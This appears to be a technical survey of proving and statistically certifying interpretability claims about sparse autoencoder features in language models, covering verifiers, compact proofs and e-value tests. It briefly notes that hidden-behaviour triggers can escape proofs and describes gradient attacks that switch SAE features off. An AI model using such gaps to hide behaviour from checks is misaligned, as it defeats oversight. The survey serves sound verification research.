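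Many pairs of features may never occur together in a given dataset, because features differ greatly in frequency and tend to occur with related ones. A proof can save work by ignoring these pairs. If all 131,072 features were equally common and independent, any given pair would occur together about once in 4.2 million tokens. A dataset of 8.5 billion tokens would then contain practically every pair, and ignoring the rest would save almost no work. A theorem that ignores absent pairs doesn't cover new text in which one of them occurs, and the trigger for a hidden behaviour could be such text.

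$C$ can also group similar inputs. If it sorts the tokens into 1,000 clusters that each use only 1,000 features, each cluster has about 500,000 pairs, so there are at most 500 million to check instead of 8.6 billion. $C$ only has to check that each token's active features are on its cluster's list. The reduction disappears if clusters need long lists, for example because a text mixes several subjects. Smaller clusters can also give tighter bounds, but $C$ then has to check common pairs again in many of them, and with one token per cluster the method becomes brute force.

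$C$ could instead check a random sample of pairs. If it tests a million of the 8.6 billion and finds no strong interaction, we can be 95% confident that at most about three pairs in a million interact strongly. That still allows nearly 26,000 strong interactions, and the bound no longer holds with certainty. Gross suggested to Filan that sampling could also reduce the work of encoding the dataset. Dictionary size can matter even for guarantees based on sampled text, because one of Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's bounds includes a term for the number of possible pools of features.

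Adding up the errors from single features, without considering pairs, takes the least computation, with only one pass per feature. Gross expects this to give "horrendous" errors. With 100 features active, $C$ would have to treat each one as the strongest, while also allowing for the other 99 to each be as large as when they dominate. Considering more features together gives tighter bounds but quickly requires too much computation, since 131,072 features form about $4 \times 10^{14}$ triples. Gross would therefore start with pairs and use larger groups only in the parts of the network where several features interact.

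### A larger description with less computation

A dictionary can be much larger than the model it helps to explain. A crosscoder with 131,072 features that reconstructs Llama-3-8B's starting vector and the output of all 32 layers needs about 17.7 billion numbers for its directions alone, more than twice as many as the model has weights. Filan suggested to Gross that a crosscoder proof mostly compresses the model. Gross disagreed, arguing that a compact proof compresses the computation of running the model on every data point, and that this computation can become shorter even when the description of the network becomes longer.

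For example, the first matrix of a ReLU MLP with Llama's dimensions has about 59 million entries, so multiplying a vector by it takes about 59 million multiplications. A table of every feature's contribution to every neuron has 1.9 billion entries, 32 times as many. But a token with 64 active features uses only 64 rows of the table, so computing the neurons' inputs takes fewer than a million multiplications, 1/64 as many as with the matrix.

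This works because few features are active at once. If $k$ grew in proportion to the dictionary, the advantage would disappear at $k = 4{,}096$, where each token would need as many rows as the original matrix has columns. The method also doesn't help with the MLP's second matrix if most neurons are active. The size of the dataset matters so much because the table must save more computation across all the tokens than it takes to build.

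### Finding a proof and checking it

Brute force is the better way to find a model's loss on a dataset just once, because the model runs that produce the encoded dataset already give the exact loss. For the crosscoder considered here, the encoder adds about 2.4 passes per token, not counting training. The proof saves compute only for people who check it afterwards.

Gross nevertheless has a reason to measure only the computation needed to check a proof. He told Filan that proofs could give a powerful optimisation system a target it can't meet by cheating. When a language model labels another model's neurons, researchers can't easily tell how far to trust the labels. If the labelling model produces a proof instead, they can judge its understanding by how short the proof is and how tight the bound is, however much computation the search took.

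AI systems have made that search easier. They can now find hard proofs and, as with Nelson and colleagues' theorem in 2026, help translate them into Lean. They could also look for good clusters and better dictionaries.

This help doesn't reduce the number of steps a given $C$ takes to run. If $C$ tests 8.6 billion pairs at one pass each, it takes 8.6 billion passes regardless of who or what designed it. An AI system can make checking faster only by finding a different computation that needs fewer steps, and the hardness results for the restricted isometry property suggest that sometimes there may not be one.

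## Certifying a single feature with network verifiers

Checking pairs takes so much computation because a crosscoder proof covers the whole dictionary. A theorem about one feature can leave out most of the others, and some facts about that feature follow almost directly from its weights.

### Bounds at the feature's own layer

Suppose a ReLU feature has an encoder vector of length 1 and is active with strength 3 on an activation vector $x$. The strength comes from one weighted sum, and moving $x$ by a distance $r$ changes that sum by at most $r$, so the feature stays active on every vector less than 3 away from $x$. For an encoder vector $e_i$ of any length and a feature strength $z_i$, this distance is $z_i / \lVert e_i \rVert$.

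*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) describes the same kind of certificate for classifiers. Roughly, dividing the winning class's lead by the network's Lipschitz constant gives a distance within which the classification can't change. For deep networks, the easily computed constant is usually far too large, so the certified distance is tiny. For a single feature, the distance is exact, because moving $x$ by 3 directly against the encoder vector switches the feature off.

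A JumpReLU feature with threshold 1 and the same weighted sum of 3 is safe up to a distance of 2. Under TopK, the feature stays active as long as no currently inactive feature overtakes it. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s weighted sum, a safe distance is

$$r = \min_{j \text{ inactive}} \frac{p_i - p_j}{\lVert e_i - e_j \rVert}$$

If the strongest inactive feature has a sum of 2.9 and the two encoder vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, $r$ is at most $0.1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.07. Under ReLU, the same feature would stay active up to a distance of 3.

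Part of the feature's effect on the output is just as easy to find. The feature adds $z_i w_i$ to the residual stream, and this term remains after the last layer. Its direct contribution to a token's score is $z_i$ times the dot product of $w_i$ and the token's output vector. If the dot products are 0.5 for "Paris" and 0.1 for "London", then $z_i = 3$ raises the score of "Paris" relative to "London" by 1.2.

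Most models also normalise the final vector before computing scores. If that step divides the vector by 4, the feature adds only 0.3 to the lead. The divisor depends on everything else in the vector, so a claim about the feature's effect across many texts needs bounds on the divisor. For a feature after the last layer, normalisation is the only remaining complication. An earlier feature can also affect later layers, whose outputs may strengthen or cancel its direct contribution.

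### From vectors to texts

An activation claim is about texts, and a bound on vectors doesn't show which texts produce them. The bound doesn't support the feature's label either. Brau and colleagues note that a certificate shows that a classification is stable, not that it is correct. If a "French" feature is mistakenly active with strength 3 on a German sentence, it has the same safe distance as when it is active with strength 3 on a French sentence.

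Proving something about a set of texts requires tracking that set through the layers below the dictionary. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{51}$ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that any sound verifier may have to try every text in the set if it treats the model as a black box. Practical verification therefore needs a set with a compact description, such as a pattern or a logical constraint.

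The usual approach is to replace the texts with a region of vectors. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, enclose the input vectors of all of a word's synonyms in the smallest convex shape that contains them. One shape per word covers every combination of synonyms, so 20 shapes cover the roughly $10^{14}$ versions of a 20-word sentence with five options for each word. The shapes also contain points between the synonyms that correspond to no word, so a proof may fail because of inputs that can't occur. A simpler and more common choice is to let every number in the input vectors vary by up to some $\varepsilon$.

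### How verifiers follow a region through a network

Interval bound propagation loses track of how quantities depend on one another. CROWN, a widely used method, avoids this by bounding each quantity above and below by linear functions of the original inputs. Dependencies then cancel as they should. But ReLU isn't linear, so if a neuron's input $x$ can lie anywhere between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, CROWN uses the upper bound

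$$\text{ReLU}(x) \le \frac{u}{u-l}(x - l)$$

For inputs between $-1$ and $1$, this allows an output of 0.5 at $x = 0$, where the true output is 0. Every neuron that might be either active or inactive adds similar slack, and later layers can magnify it. The effect of cruder bounds grows quickly with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) used intervals for some of the intermediate steps in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, the final bounds moved by up to 6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

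If the bounds are too loose to settle a question, a verifier can split it into two cases, one with a neuron active and one with it inactive, and compute new bounds for each. Repeating this is called branch and bound. It eventually settles any such question about a ReLU network, but the problem is NP-complete, and 50 undecided neurons can lead to $10^{15}$ cases.

Attention is harder to bound than ordinary network layers because it multiplies two uncertain quantities. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), which introduced the first verifier for transformers, bounds each product with linear functions. For a query entry $q$ and a key entry $k$, both between $-1$ and $1$, one valid bound is $qk \le q - k + 1$. It is exact at $q = k = 1$, but at $q = 1$, $k = -1$ it gives 3 when the true product is $-1$. The bound $qk \le k - q + 1$ is exact there but equally loose at $q = -1$, $k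 = 1$. An attention score adds up many such products, and the softmax also needs bounds. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) shows that tighter softmax bounds certify more cases in small attention networks.

In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) search for the best blend of the two bounds on each product. They tested ten transformers, with one to six layers, that classify reviews as positive or negative, and certified how far one word's vector could move without changing the answer. Their method did about as well as the earlier one on one-layer transformers, but on six-layer ones it certified distances up to 3.6 times as large, because more slack had accumulated for it to remove.

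The size of a dictionary is a much smaller obstacle than the transformer layers before and after it. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed CROWN bounds for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 ReLU neurons, the shape of a large SAE's encoder, using about 27 GB of memory on one GPU.

### The largest language models verified so far

As of late 2026, the largest language models with certificates of this kind appear to be GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 Medium (355 million). In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a region of activations with polynomials, which can represent products of queries and keys without the slack of linear bounds. For GPT-2 Small, they certified that the predicted next token stays the same throughout a small region around an input. They also certified which token an attention head attends to most.

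The attention certificates revealed a difference that ordinary inspection had missed between heads 1 and 10 in GPT-2 Small's first layer. Earlier researchers had found that both attend to a previous occurrence of the same word. Zhang and colleagues tested them on 60 prompts, letting every entry of the input vectors vary by up to 0.0005. Head 10's main target was provably stable on all 60 prompts, while head 1's was provably stable on only one. Head 10 still passed on 95% of prompts at 0.001 but failed at 0.002.

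For GPT-2 Medium, they certified stable attention in 41.1% of cases, taking about 45 minutes per example. A search for counterexamples found none in 90.9% of cases, so many of the uncertified cases may be stable too.

These regions are very small. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a variation of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the change from swapping a token for its nearest neighbour, so the region contains no text except the original. The results that span several layers also depend on an error term that the researchers estimated from samples and multiplied by 1.5 or 2 for safety. They give a proved bound on this term as a fallback, but it is much looser. They found no counterexample in 450 checks, which is good evidence for the certificates but not a strict proof.

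Ladner and Althoff apply verifiers to learned dictionaries, one layer at a time. Their verifier takes a region of activation vectors and bounds the largest difference between a vector and its SAE reconstruction. It also computes how many of the original sentence's 20 strongest features are guaranteed to stay in the top 20 throughout the region. In GPT-2's layer 1, they verified that the SAE typically reconstructs every entry to within 1. The error bounds were much larger in later layers. This wasn't only because the bounds were loose, since attacks found actual vectors with large errors there.

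They then retrained the layer-6 SAE with the verifier's bound as part of the loss. The verified error fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell by 81%, to 13.9. But only two or three of the top 20 features provably stayed in the top 20. Ladner and Althoff think GPT-2 itself is partly responsible, since replacing one word with a synonym changes its predicted next token 21% of the time.

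Small changes to many entries of an activation vector can together switch off a feature. GPT-2 Small's activation vectors have 768 entries. If an encoder vector of length 1 has entries of equal size, changing every entry of $x$ by 0.11 in the worst direction is enough to switch off a feature of strength 3. Real changes are rarely all in the worst direction, but a proof that uses only the range of each entry can't rule this out.

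Ladner and Althoff's certificates also don't extend to the input text. Their verifier can't yet propagate the synonym region through the whole model, so at each layer they build a new region around the activations from the perturbed sentences they ran. A synonym combination they didn't run might produce a vector outside that region.

### Features that switch on with a jump

Ladner and Althoff note that GPT-2's dictionaries use ReLU, while the Gemma Scope collection for Google's Gemma models uses JumpReLU and the Llama Scope collection uses TopK. A theorem that assumes a finite Lipschitz constant for the SAE therefore doesn't cover many of the dictionaries for newer models.

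Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, prove such a theorem about pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero to save computation. If pruning moves an activation vector by $\delta$ and the SAE has Lipschitz constant $L$, the SAE's reconstruction error grows by at most $(1+L)\lVert \delta \rVert$. They justify the Lipschitz assumption for ReLU and GELU, a smooth alternative, but their main experiments use Gemma Scope SAEs.

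With JumpReLU, a threshold of 1, and encoder and decoder vectors of length 1, moving $x$ by 0.002 across the threshold can move the reconstruction by about 1. The experimental results may still describe typical activations well, but the theorem doesn't explain those results.

A verifier can handle the jump by treating the two sides of the threshold as separate cases. The function is linear within each case, but ten features near their thresholds can produce 1,024 cases. The verifier can instead use a region small enough that no feature crosses its threshold. The feature closest to switching limits the size of that region, and in a dictionary of 131,072 features, at least one is likely to be very close to its threshold.

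This problem mainly affects claims about the reconstruction. A proof that one JumpReLU feature stays active needs to cover only that feature's threshold, while a proof under TopK must also cover the competing features.

### A network that recovers every sparse code

The strongest result about reading sparse features comes from small networks built for that purpose. *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing* (Bunel, Dvijotham et al., 2024) multiplies a vector of $n$ entries, only five of them nonzero, by a matrix to get $m < n$ measurements. A ReLU network must then identify the nonzero entries from the measurements. In dictionary-learning terms, the entries are feature strengths, the columns of the matrix are feature directions, and the measurements are the activation vector.

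They proved that their networks make no mistakes for $n = 30$, 40 and 50, provided that every nonzero entry lies between a fixed minimum and 1. One network recovers 50 possible features from 30 measurements. The activation claim therefore holds for these networks on every allowed input, with no false alarms or misses.

The verifier first bounds each output over all sparse inputs at once. To do this, it minimizes a weighted sum in which only a few entries can be nonzero, which takes little more than sorting. Suppose the weights are $0.8$, $-0.3$ and $-0.6$, exactly two entries are nonzero, and those entries lie between 0.5 and 1. The smallest contributions are then $0.4$, $-0.3$ and $-0.6$, and the two lowest add up to $-0.9$. When the resulting bound on the output is too loose, the verifier splits the inputs according to which entry is the next nonzero. With $n = 50$, there are about 2.1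 million possible sets of five entries, but the verifier can often settle many of them together.

Proofs took anywhere from seconds to hours, and took longest when there were few measurements. Bunel and colleagues suggest that fewer measurements require a more nonlinear network, which makes linear bounds looser. Learning the measurement matrix together with the network made the proofs faster.

The networks can handle more active features than coherence alone can guarantee. For 30 features in 15 dimensions, the coherence-based uniqueness theorem covers at most three active features, whatever the matrix, but Bunel and colleagues verified a network for five. The minimum strength helps because it excludes features that are almost inactive. Basis pursuit, a standard recovery method that doesn't use this minimum, failed on at least one allowed input in the same setting.

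An SAE's encoder, by contrast, computes each feature from a single weighted sum. With a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder, the sorting step alone would give an exact answer for any allowed set of sparse codes, without checking each of the roughly $10^{238}$ ways to choose 64 active features from 131,072. The answer would probably be that the encoder makes mistakes, because the overlaps between random directions can add up to enough interference to activate a feature falsely. Bunel and colleagues trained their networks on difficult inputs, and those networks have hidden layers that can correct for such interference.

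The test also requires knowing the true directions. For a language model, we would have to assume that the dictionary's own directions are correct and that the activation vector contains nothing else. The reconstruction errors show that the second assumption is false.

### Circuits with provable guarantees

Verifiers can also certify which parts of a network matter. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for circuits in image models, where a circuit is a subset of the model's neurons or filters. They prove three kinds of property:

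- Input robustness: with all other components set to a constant such as zero, the circuit's output stays within a tolerance of the full model's output for every input in a region.
- Patching robustness: the circuit's output on a given image stays within the tolerance when the other components take any values that inputs in a region could give them.
- Minimality: the circuit has no unnecessary components, in one of several senses.

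To check the first property, they join the full model and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and a verifier bounds the difference between their outputs. For patching robustness, the full model and the circuit receive different inputs, and the full model supplies the values of the components outside the circuit.

The table gives the average time to find one circuit of each kind. The last column shows how often circuits found by testing sampled inputs turned out to be input-robust.

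| Task | Components | Input-robust circuit | Patching-robust circuit | Sampled circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 180 s | 176 s | 9.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 612 s | 715 s | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 991 s | 2,907 s | 27.6% |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 72 filters | 2,971 s | 5,409 s | 46.5% |

Sampling took less than a second, but most of the circuits it found failed somewhere in the region. The certified circuits were only slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, for example, they averaged 19 filters, compared with 16 for the sampled ones.

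Testing components one at a time can make a circuit look minimal when it isn't. Suppose three components output the bits $b$, $a$ and $a$, and the network combines them with exclusive-or. The two copies of $a$ cancel, so the result is $b$. Removing any one component gives the wrong answer, but removing both copies of $a$ changes nothing. Two learned features that cancel each other's effects would cause the same problem. Hadad and colleagues prove that a simple search avoids it if adding components never makes a valid circuit invalid, and they give conditions under which that holds.

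An effect claim about an SAE feature would fit this method well. A verifier could compare two copies of the layers after the dictionary, one receiving $x$ and the other $x - z_i w_i$, and bound the difference in a token's score over a region of vectors and strengths. If the region specifies the range of $z_i$, the proof doesn't need the encoder, so jumps at thresholds don't affect it. Letting the strengths of the other features vary would give a version of patching robustness, showing that the effect doesn't depend on which other features are active.

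However, the later layers would be transformer layers, and Hadad and colleagues' largest model is a small image network. Finding a whole circuit of features would also take many queries. Their search took about 41 seconds per filter on CIFAR-10. At that rate, 131,072 features would take two months, and each query about a language model would be much harder. A claim about one feature in the last layer or two of a small model is more realistic, since it needs few queries and involves few layers.

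### How small edits change features

Better verifiers can't certify a false claim. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how easily changing one token alters which features are active. They used SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B, with short texts such as headlines, film reviews and harmful requests. At each position in a text, they used gradients to search for the replacement token that best changed the features. They also tried adding one token at the end.

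For Gemma 2 9B, these attacks could switch more than 60% of the selected features on or off, and about 90% when the goal was to switch them off. Replacing one token could also leave only 20% to 30% of the original features active. The attacks consistently failed only when trying to activate the least active features, many of which are probably dead.

If such an attack switches a feature off, the claim that the feature stays active on every text one token away is false. The feature's label may still be right, since a new token can change what a text means. Li and colleagues checked for this by training linear probes to detect broad properties, such as whether a headline is about business. The probes' miss rate was at most 4.5 percentage points higher on the altered texts than on the originals, so the model still represented these properties. But a new token can remove a feature's narrower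 subject without changing the broad property.

In a fairer test, Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, only 66% to 73% of the active features stayed the same, but none of the individual features they had selected switched on or off.

Robustness also varies between models. Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 strongest SAE features before and after replacing one word with a synonym, using attacks to find harmful replacements. Averaged over layers, the overlap was equivalent to about 11 shared features in GPT-2 and 17 or 18 in Gemma 2 2B. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to about 5 features in GPT-2 and 14 in Gemma 2 2B.

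A certificate that covers synonyms therefore looks more achievable for a strongly active feature in Gemma 2 2B than for one in GPT-2, although Gemma is far larger than any model that verifiers have handled from input to output. The claim would be easier to prove if it required only that the feature stay active, whatever its rank.

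## Statistical certificates and heuristic estimates

No verifier can yet follow a set of texts through a model the size of Llama-3-8B. Sampling gives non-vacuous guarantees at that size, as long as rare texts and texts from unsampled sources don't matter. Heuristic estimates can cover much rarer events, but they don't guarantee anything because their assumptions may be false.

### Certifying a model through its dictionary

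Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ask whether an SAE preserves enough of a language model's computation to bound the model's loss. They replace the activations at one layer with SAE reconstructions and use this patched model as a proxy for the original. Because the later layers run on the reconstructions, the measured loss already includes their effect on the reconstruction error, so the bound needs no Lipschitz constants.

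Hoeffding's inequality requires a loss with a limited range, but a model's loss has no upper limit, because the model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore average the model's probabilities with those of uniform guessing. With Llama's vocabulary, the loss then lies between about 1 and 17.97 bits per token, a width of $\Delta = 16.97$. They compute all their losses from these smoothed predictions.

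The bound also depends on a feature pool. The researchers run the model on 2.24 million tokens of web text and record every feature that is among the 64 strongest on any token. At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, this pool contains 130,700 of the dictionary's 131,072 features. The proxy may use only features in the pool, so it no longer matches the full SAE reconstruction if one of the 64 strongest features on a token in new text lies outside the pool.

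To get from the proxy's loss to the model's, the bound adds the average gap between the model's loss and its loss with the full reconstruction. It then adds a penalty for texts that need a feature outside the pool. The loss can't change by more than $\Delta$, so this penalty is at most $\Delta$ times the share $\eta$ of such texts. The researchers measure all three quantities on $N$ new texts of 32 tokens each, and each measurement needs a correction for sampling error. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

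$$R(M) \;\le\; \hat R_{\text{proxy}} + \hat\varepsilon_{\text{gap}} + \Delta\hat\eta + \Delta\left(2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(6/\delta)}{2N}}\right)$$

This table works out the bound for layer 30 of Llama-3-8B with 10,000 texts and 95% confidence.

| Term | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy loss | Measured | 6.206 |
| Reconstruction gap | Measured | 0.915 |
| Pool mismatch | 0.29% of texts × 16.97 | 0.049 |
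| Sampling error | About 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.26 | 0.748 |
| Total | | 7.92 |

The total is well below the 16.97 bits of uniform guessing, so the certificate isn't vacuous, but that standard is easy to meet. On its own, a bound of 7.92 bits would still hold if about a fifth of all texts had the highest possible loss and the rest had Llama's usual loss.

Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the model, with the same 10,000 texts, gives a tighter bound of 5.50 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this, but the direct bound doesn't involve the SAE, so it can't be used to judge the SAE's quality. Their certificate is looser mainly because it counts the loss added by reconstruction twice. The proxy's loss is already about 0.9 bits above the model's 5.29, and the gap adds another 0.9. Even with unlimited samples, the certificate would only fall to 7.17 bits.

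The gap is more informative than the total for judging the dictionary. Adding the gap's sampling error of 0.263 gives 1.18 bits. So, with more than 98% confidence, using the reconstruction changes the loss on a text by at most 1.18 bits on average, which is a replacement claim with a definite $\varepsilon$. The change is not negligible, since the patched model's most likely next token matches the original's only 67% of the time.

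### What the feature pool adds

A stricter version of the certificate controls the proxy's loss for every pool of the same size at once. There are $\binom{m}{P}$ ways to choose $P$ features from $m$, and the natural logarithm of this number is the feature-pool complexity. It enters the sampling correction for the proxy's loss:

$$\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\binom{m}{P} + \ln(3/\delta)}{2N}}$$

At layer 30, choosing a pool amounts to choosing the 372 features to leave out, and the complexity is 2,549. This raises the correction from 0.24 to 6.06 bits and the certificate from 7.92 to 13.74 bits. The complexity is greatest when the pool contains half of the dictionary. At layer 4, where the pool contains 55%, the complexity is about 90,000 and the correction would be 36 bits.

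Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal note that ordinary certification doesn't need the stricter version, because they fix the pool before drawing the test texts. They use the stricter version as a stress test, and all three of their models pass. The table gives losses and bounds in bits.

| Model | Texts | Model's loss | Direct bound | SAE certificate | Stricter certificate | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
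| GPT-2 Small | 2,000 | 7.19 | 7.62 | 9.18 | 13.96 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 3,008 | 5.94 | 6.34 | 8.34 | 16.91 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5,008 | 5.30 | 5.59 | 8.24 | 16.46 | 16.97 |

The models' dictionaries and layers differ as well as their sizes, so the table doesn't show that larger models are harder to certify.

The certificate also depends on how much text is used to build the pool. With 0.28 million tokens instead of 2.24 million, a quarter of the test texts needed a Llama feature outside the pool, and the certificate rose from 7.92 to 12.05 bits.

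Another experiment shows that rare features matter little to the average loss. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal removed every Llama feature that had appeared fewer than 50 times while building the pool. This took out 14% of the dictionary, and 89% of the test texts then needed a missing feature. The proxy's loss rose by only 0.0001 bits, but the certificate rose to 22.9 bits because the bound must hold even if a missing feature does the greatest possible damage.

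The bound is therefore very pessimistic about missing features. But the experiment shows that a low average loss provides almost no evidence about any particular rare feature.

### Early layers

The certificate depends heavily on where the dictionary sits in Llama-3-8B. In this table, the limit is the value the certificate approaches as the number of texts grows. The last column shows how often the patched model and the original agree on the most likely next token.

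| Layer | Proxy loss | Reconstruction gap | Limit | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 26.29 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 15.15 | 9.86 | 25.24 | 0.0% |
| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 19.32 | 14.7% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 17.05 | 18.1% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 12.52 | 36.2% |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 10.72 | 46.6% |
| 28 | 7.84 | 2.56 | 10.55 | 49.6% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 67.0% |

At layers 4 to 16, the limit is above the 16.97 bits of uniform guessing, so no number of texts can give a useful certificate for these dictionaries. At layer 16, the limit is only 0.08 bits too high. At layers 4 and 8, the certificate fails because the patched model has lost nearly all ability to predict text, not because the bound is loose.

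To find the cause, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the model with the proxy at successive layers after the replacement. Errors introduced at layers 4 and 8 grew sharply within one or two layers, while errors introduced at layer 24 or later started smaller and hardly grew. These measurements on real text are not worst-case bounds. GPT-2 Small, by contrast, had similar certificates at every layer they tested.

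The experimental setup may explain part of the damage. The Llama dictionaries normally keep 192 features active, but the researchers kept 64 so that all three models had the same sparsity. At layer 30, keeping 128 cut the texts needed for the stricter certificate from about 5,000 to about 1,000. The early layers might also do better with more active features.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also recomputed the bounds on corrupted text while keeping the pool from clean text. The certificates stayed below uniform guessing when 15% of the tokens were replaced at random, but became vacuous on sequences of random tokens.

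They also state that the certificate concerns average predictive loss, not the meaning of any feature. In one test, they randomly reassigned each feature's strength to a different feature, and the reconstruction gap rose substantially in all three models. The dictionary's directions therefore matter, but they point out that the gap could also rise for a dictionary that nobody can interpret.

### Testing features one at a time

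Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal increased the number of texts in steps and reported the first size at which the stricter certificate beat uniform guessing. They warn that the 95% guarantee doesn't cover this way of choosing the sample size. Each check is another chance to succeed by luck, so a researcher who keeps checking and stops at the first success will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

Anytime-valid tests allow a researcher to check the results as often as they like. Such a test works like a bet against a hypothesis, for example that removing a feature does no more harm than removing a comparison feature. Suppose the researcher removes each feature in a separate run on every prompt and records which removal does more harm. If the hypothesis is true and there are no ties, either outcome has probability one half.

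A gambler starts with 1 unit and, in each round, stakes half of their wealth on the feature doing more harm. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. These factors average to 1, so the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1 if the hypothesis is true. This wealth is an e-value, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 under the hypothesis. By Ville's inequality, the probability under the hypothesis that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. Eight wins in a row raise the wealth to about 25.6, above the threshold of 20 for $\alpha = 0.05$, so the researcher can stop and reject the hypothesis.

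Testing every feature in a dictionary can also produce many false positives. Nasermoghadasi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, used 300 prompts to look for correlates of failure among 24,576 features of GPT-2 Small. Even if none of that many features were related to failure, testing each at the 5% level would produce about 1,200 false positives. Researchers therefore often control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the features they report.

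Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, from the 2026 ICML conference, does this with e-values. The criterion is causal necessity, which Khera tests with paired runs that ablate (remove) a feature. A procedure named e-BH then decides which features to report. It sorts the e-values of all $K$ candidates from largest to smallest and finds the largest $k$ for which

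$$e_{(k)} \;\ge\; \frac{K}{\alpha k}$$

The procedure reports the top $k$ features. It works under any dependence among the e-values, which matters because SAE features overlap and often respond to the same prompts.

With 89 candidates and $\alpha = 0.05$, reporting six features requires each to have an e-value of at least 297, which would take the gambler 15 wins in a row. With a dictionary of 131,072 features, reporting one would require an e-value of 2.6 million, or 37 wins in a row. The number of wins needed per feature therefore grows only with the logarithm of the dictionary size. The total number of runs grows roughly in proportion to the dictionary size, much more slowly than if every pair were checked.

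Khera first tried the method on an artificial task with known answers, where it reported no false features in ten runs and found real ones in proportion to the size of their effects. Khera then tested it on GPT-2 Small doing indirect object identification, in which the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Of 89 candidate features, the method reported six, and five of those have published interpretations that fit the task.

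On the same data, a competing method, Model-X knockoffs, yielded none. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) had earlier proposed this method for SAE features. It compares each feature with a synthetic copy that has similar correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the task.

A feature that passes Khera's test has a statistically supported effect on prompts from one narrow task. This is a weaker claim than saying the feature has an effect of at least some minimum size on every text. The other 83 candidates did not pass, but they might have effects too small to detect, or other features might carry the same information and compensate when they are removed.

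The test doesn't establish that a feature's label is correct either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) intervened on the features most strongly associated with particular concepts to see whether this specifically affected the model's behaviour on those concepts. A strong association didn't guarantee a specific effect.

Testing groups of features is easier, but it doesn't identify which members matter. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared the effect of removing single-token features in Gemma-2-2B with that of removing random groups of the same size. The difference was significant in all 26 layers with one set of dictionaries and in 24 of 25 with another. The remaining layer had a p-value of 0.047, which was significant on its own but not after correction for the number of layers.

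### Measuring the size of an effect

Betting can also give a range for the average size of an effect. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, defines a wealth process for every possible average $m$:

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t (B_t - m)\big)$$

Here $B_t$ is the measured effect on prompt $t$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\lambda_t$ is the bet, which may depend only on earlier results. The range consists of the values of $m$ for which the wealth is still below $1/\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true average stays inside the range at every sample size.

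A simpler method applies Hoeffding's inequality at every sample size and divides the allowed error probability among them. After 2,000 prompts, it gives a margin of 0.070 on either side of the measured average, compared with 0.030 when the inequality is applied only once, at a sample size fixed in advance. In Asiaee's experiments on GPT-2 Small, the betting method gave a margin of about 0.005 because the measurements varied little.

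Those experiments also used indirect object identification, but they tested attention heads. Asiaee ran the model on corrupted prompts and reset the activity of 13 heads to its values on the original prompts. On average, this recovered 97.2% of the lost preference for the right name. The betting method certified a recovery of at least 90% after 102 prompts and at least 95% after 357. The same calculation would apply to the average effect of an SAE feature.

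The result depends on how the researcher intervenes. In a small network that classifies digits, Asiaee swapped internal values between inputs and checked whether a pruned copy still agreed with the original. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. A certificate for a feature therefore has to specify both the texts and the intervention. Asiaee also cautions that a precise estimate doesn't show that the chosen measure captures the mechanism of interest.

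### Sampling the parts that a proof can't handle

Sampling can also support a proof. It could be applied to the structureless noise in the Max-of-K models, which the proof that takes the least compute greatly overestimates. In the interview with Gross, Filan suggested computing a random selection of the noise table's entries. Gross thought this was a great approach and was looking for someone to try it.

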